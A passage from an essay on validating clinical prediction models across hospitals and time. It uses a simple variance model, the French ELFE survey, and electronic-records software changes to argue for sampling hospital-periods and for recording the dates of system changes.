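Many changes reach more than one hospital. Suppose a team measures its model's error rate before and after a software update in every hospital that uses Epic's records software, and finds no difference. The team has learned a great deal about that update, including how much its effect varies between hospitals. But it has only one observation about updates in general, because Epic made one change and sent it to every hospital.

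By the same calculation as for held-out hospitals, one success lets us claim with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of updates are harmless. Claiming with the same confidence that at least 90% are harmless would require 29 successes, which would take more than seven years at one major update a quarter. The updates would also have to behave like independent draws for that whole time.

The pandemic was a shared change of the same kind. Subasri and colleagues detected a shift in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. All the hospitals went through the same pandemic, so collecting data from 70 hospitals instead of seven would not have added a second one to the data.

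### Spending 100 hospital-periods

A small model shows what this does to an estimate of average risk. Let the error rate of a fixed predictor in hospital i during period t be

$$R_{it} = \mu + h_i + p_t,$$

where h is the hospital's own effect, with a variance of 4, and p is an effect common to all hospitals in that period, with a variance of 1. In percentage points, hospitals have a standard deviation of 2 and periods have a standard deviation of 1. The example ignores other noise and treats the hospitals and the periods as independent draws. If the sample has H different hospitals and T periods, all equally represented, the variance of the average is

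$$\frac{4}{H} + \frac{1}{T}.$$

A team that can collect data from 100 hospital-periods could choose them in several ways. A single hospital-period has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so dividing 5 by the variance of the average gives the equivalent number of independent hospital-periods.

| Design | Different hospitals | Variance of the average | Equivalent independent hospital-periods |
|---|---|---|---|
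| 100 hospitals in one period | 100 | 1.04 | 4.8 |
| The same 20 hospitals in each of five periods | 20 | 0.40 | 12.5 |
| 20 hospitals in each of five periods, half replaced each time | 60 | 0.27 | 18.4 |
| 20 new hospitals in each of five periods | 100 | 0.24 | 20.8 |

The first design has the largest variance, although hospitals vary four times as much as periods do. Its hospital term is only 0.04, but it samples a single period, which leaves a period term of 1 even if every hospital in the country is recruited. Returning to the same 20 hospitals in each period reduces the period term to 0.2 but leaves a hospital term of 0.2. Recruiting new hospitals in each period keeps the period term at 0.2 and cuts the hospital term to 0.04.

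The gain depends on the periods differing in whatever causes the period effect. If the team visits 20 new hospitals in each of five consecutive months, but the same software version causes the whole period effect throughout, the variance returns to 1.04. Five periods separated by software updates would reduce the variance far more than five evenly spaced dates.

A forecast is also less certain than an estimate of the average. The next period brings its own draw of p, which adds a variance of 1 to the error in predicting the average risk across all hospitals. The total is 1.24 for the design with new hospitals each time and 2.04 for the design with one period. (A change at one hospital alone, like Beth Israel's in 2008, would be a separate term in the model, and it would tend to average out across hospitals.)

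### A survey that drew hospitals and days

French researchers drew a sample of this kind for ELFE, a long-term study of more than 18,000 children born in 2011. To select the children, they independently sampled 320 maternity units and 25 days spread over the four seasons, and used the same days at every unit. Juillard, Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen (2015) worked out the theory in *Estimation under cross-classified sampling with application to a childhood survey*. According to an ELFE supplement on variance, the estimated variance has one part for the days and another for the maternity units, with a correction for the overlap between them.

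Juillard and colleagues showed that using the same days for every unit usually gives a less precise estimate than drawing separate days for each. The small model shows why. If each of 100 hospitals had its own independently drawn period, the variance would be 4/100 + 1/100 = 0.05, instead of 0.24 with five shared periods. A collector could not find 100 periods with unrelated software and protocols, but drawing dates separately for each hospital takes little effort and uses whatever variety there is.

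ELFE also shows how the choice of period limits a claim. Its 25 days cover the seasons well, but they all fall in 2011, so they provide only one draw of anything that differs from year to year.

### Collecting across time

A team that wants to cover both places and times should sample hospital-periods. It can draw hospitals at random, as in the 100-hospital proposal, and then draw the years from which each one supplies records. Past records make this possible without a long wait, but they may not stay accessible in their original form. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Two Boston Hospital CMIOs Report on Their Epic Go-Lives* (2025), Beth Israel's parent organisation converted five years of data when the hospital moved to Epic's software in June 2024, and Boston Children's Hospital, which switched at the same time, brought over three years of most types of data. Converted records may also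 hide the old format, which is needed to test the effect of a software change.

For data collected from now on, replacing half the hospitals each period is a good compromise. It is only slightly less precise than replacing all of them (0.27 against 0.24), and the hospitals that stay make it possible to measure change. If all 20 hospitals were replaced and the average error rate rose by two points, the new hospitals might simply be harder. Comparing the ten hospitals common to both periods rules out that explanation.

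The team should also record the date of every software upgrade, new laboratory test and change of protocol, because the effects of changes made close together are hard to separate afterwards. BWH Bulletin (2015) reports that Brigham and Women's Hospital switched to its new records system on 30 May 2015, the same year American hospitals adopted ICD-10. Comparing 2014 with 2016 would mix the effects of the two changes, but exact dates let the team identify the few months in which only the software had changed.

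Privacy rules can make these dates less precise. The newer MIMIC data give only a three-year block for each admission. The approximate years that Fernández-Narro and colleagues used may be off by a year, so they had to place the 2015 coding change at 2014. A collector could instead label each stay with the versions of the software, coding system and main protocols in use at the time. These labels would reveal less than an exact date and be more useful for studying the effect of a change.

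When hospitals change software at different times, a team can compare those on the old and new software in the same month, which separates the effect of the switch from the effect of the season. Healthcare Innovation describes how Beth Israel's parent organisation, which has 14 acute hospitals, moved its biggest hospitals to the new system first, then a group of community hospitals that autumn, with a third group due in September 2025. A team could have made this comparison in the summer of 2024. But all the hospitals were moving to one common configuration, so the three groups together would still provide only one draw of a new system.

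The team should freeze its predictor, test it on later patients, preferably in hospitals that supplied no training data, and report results separately for the periods before and after each recorded change. A test period with no recorded change is weak evidence that the predictor will work after the next upgrade, because it measures only ordinary drift.

### Changes with no precedent

Sampling many hospitals can make up for a short history at any one of them, because a change that is new to one hospital has often already happened at another. If hospitals replace their main software once every 15 years on average (an invented figure), ten years of records from one hospital have about an even chance of containing no replacement. A hundred hospital-years drawn from across the country would contain about seven replacements.

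No sampling design can supply examples of a kind of change that has never occurred. Before 2020, no hospital had records from a COVID-19 lockdown, so a larger sample would not have included any. If a kind of event has not happened in 20 years, a team can be 95% confident that its chance is below 14% a year, but only if the years are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which is the assumption in doubt. The calculation also doesn't measure how much damage the event would do. Pentina and Lampert's bound for changing tasks doesn't cover such an event either. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ADAPT relies on the future following past patterns, and that an event such as a new pandemic would need other strategies.

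One such strategy is to monitor the inputs. At Beth Israel in 2008, a daily count of missing measurements would have exposed the problem almost at once, because the CareVue codes stopped arriving. A change that keeps the codes but alters their meaning is harder to catch, because the team then has to wait for patients' outcomes. These took from one day to eight weeks to arrive in the four systems Kopanitsa followed.
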